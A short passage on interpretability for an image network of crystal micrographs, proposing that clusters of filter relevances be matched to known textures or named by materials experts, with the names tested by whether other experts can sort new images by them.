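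Researchers could also combine a fixed vocabulary with discovered clusters, as in the 2023 method that names clusters from a fixed collection. For the crystals, they could cluster the filter relevances and then look for the textures nearest to each cluster, leaving a cluster unmatched if no texture fits well. Materials experts could propose names for the unmatched clusters, and a second group of experts, given only the names, would sort new micrographs by them. If their sorting agreed with the network's clusters, the names would describe something that people can see. Otherwise, it would be safer to show an engineer the unnamed cluster with its example images than a misleading name.
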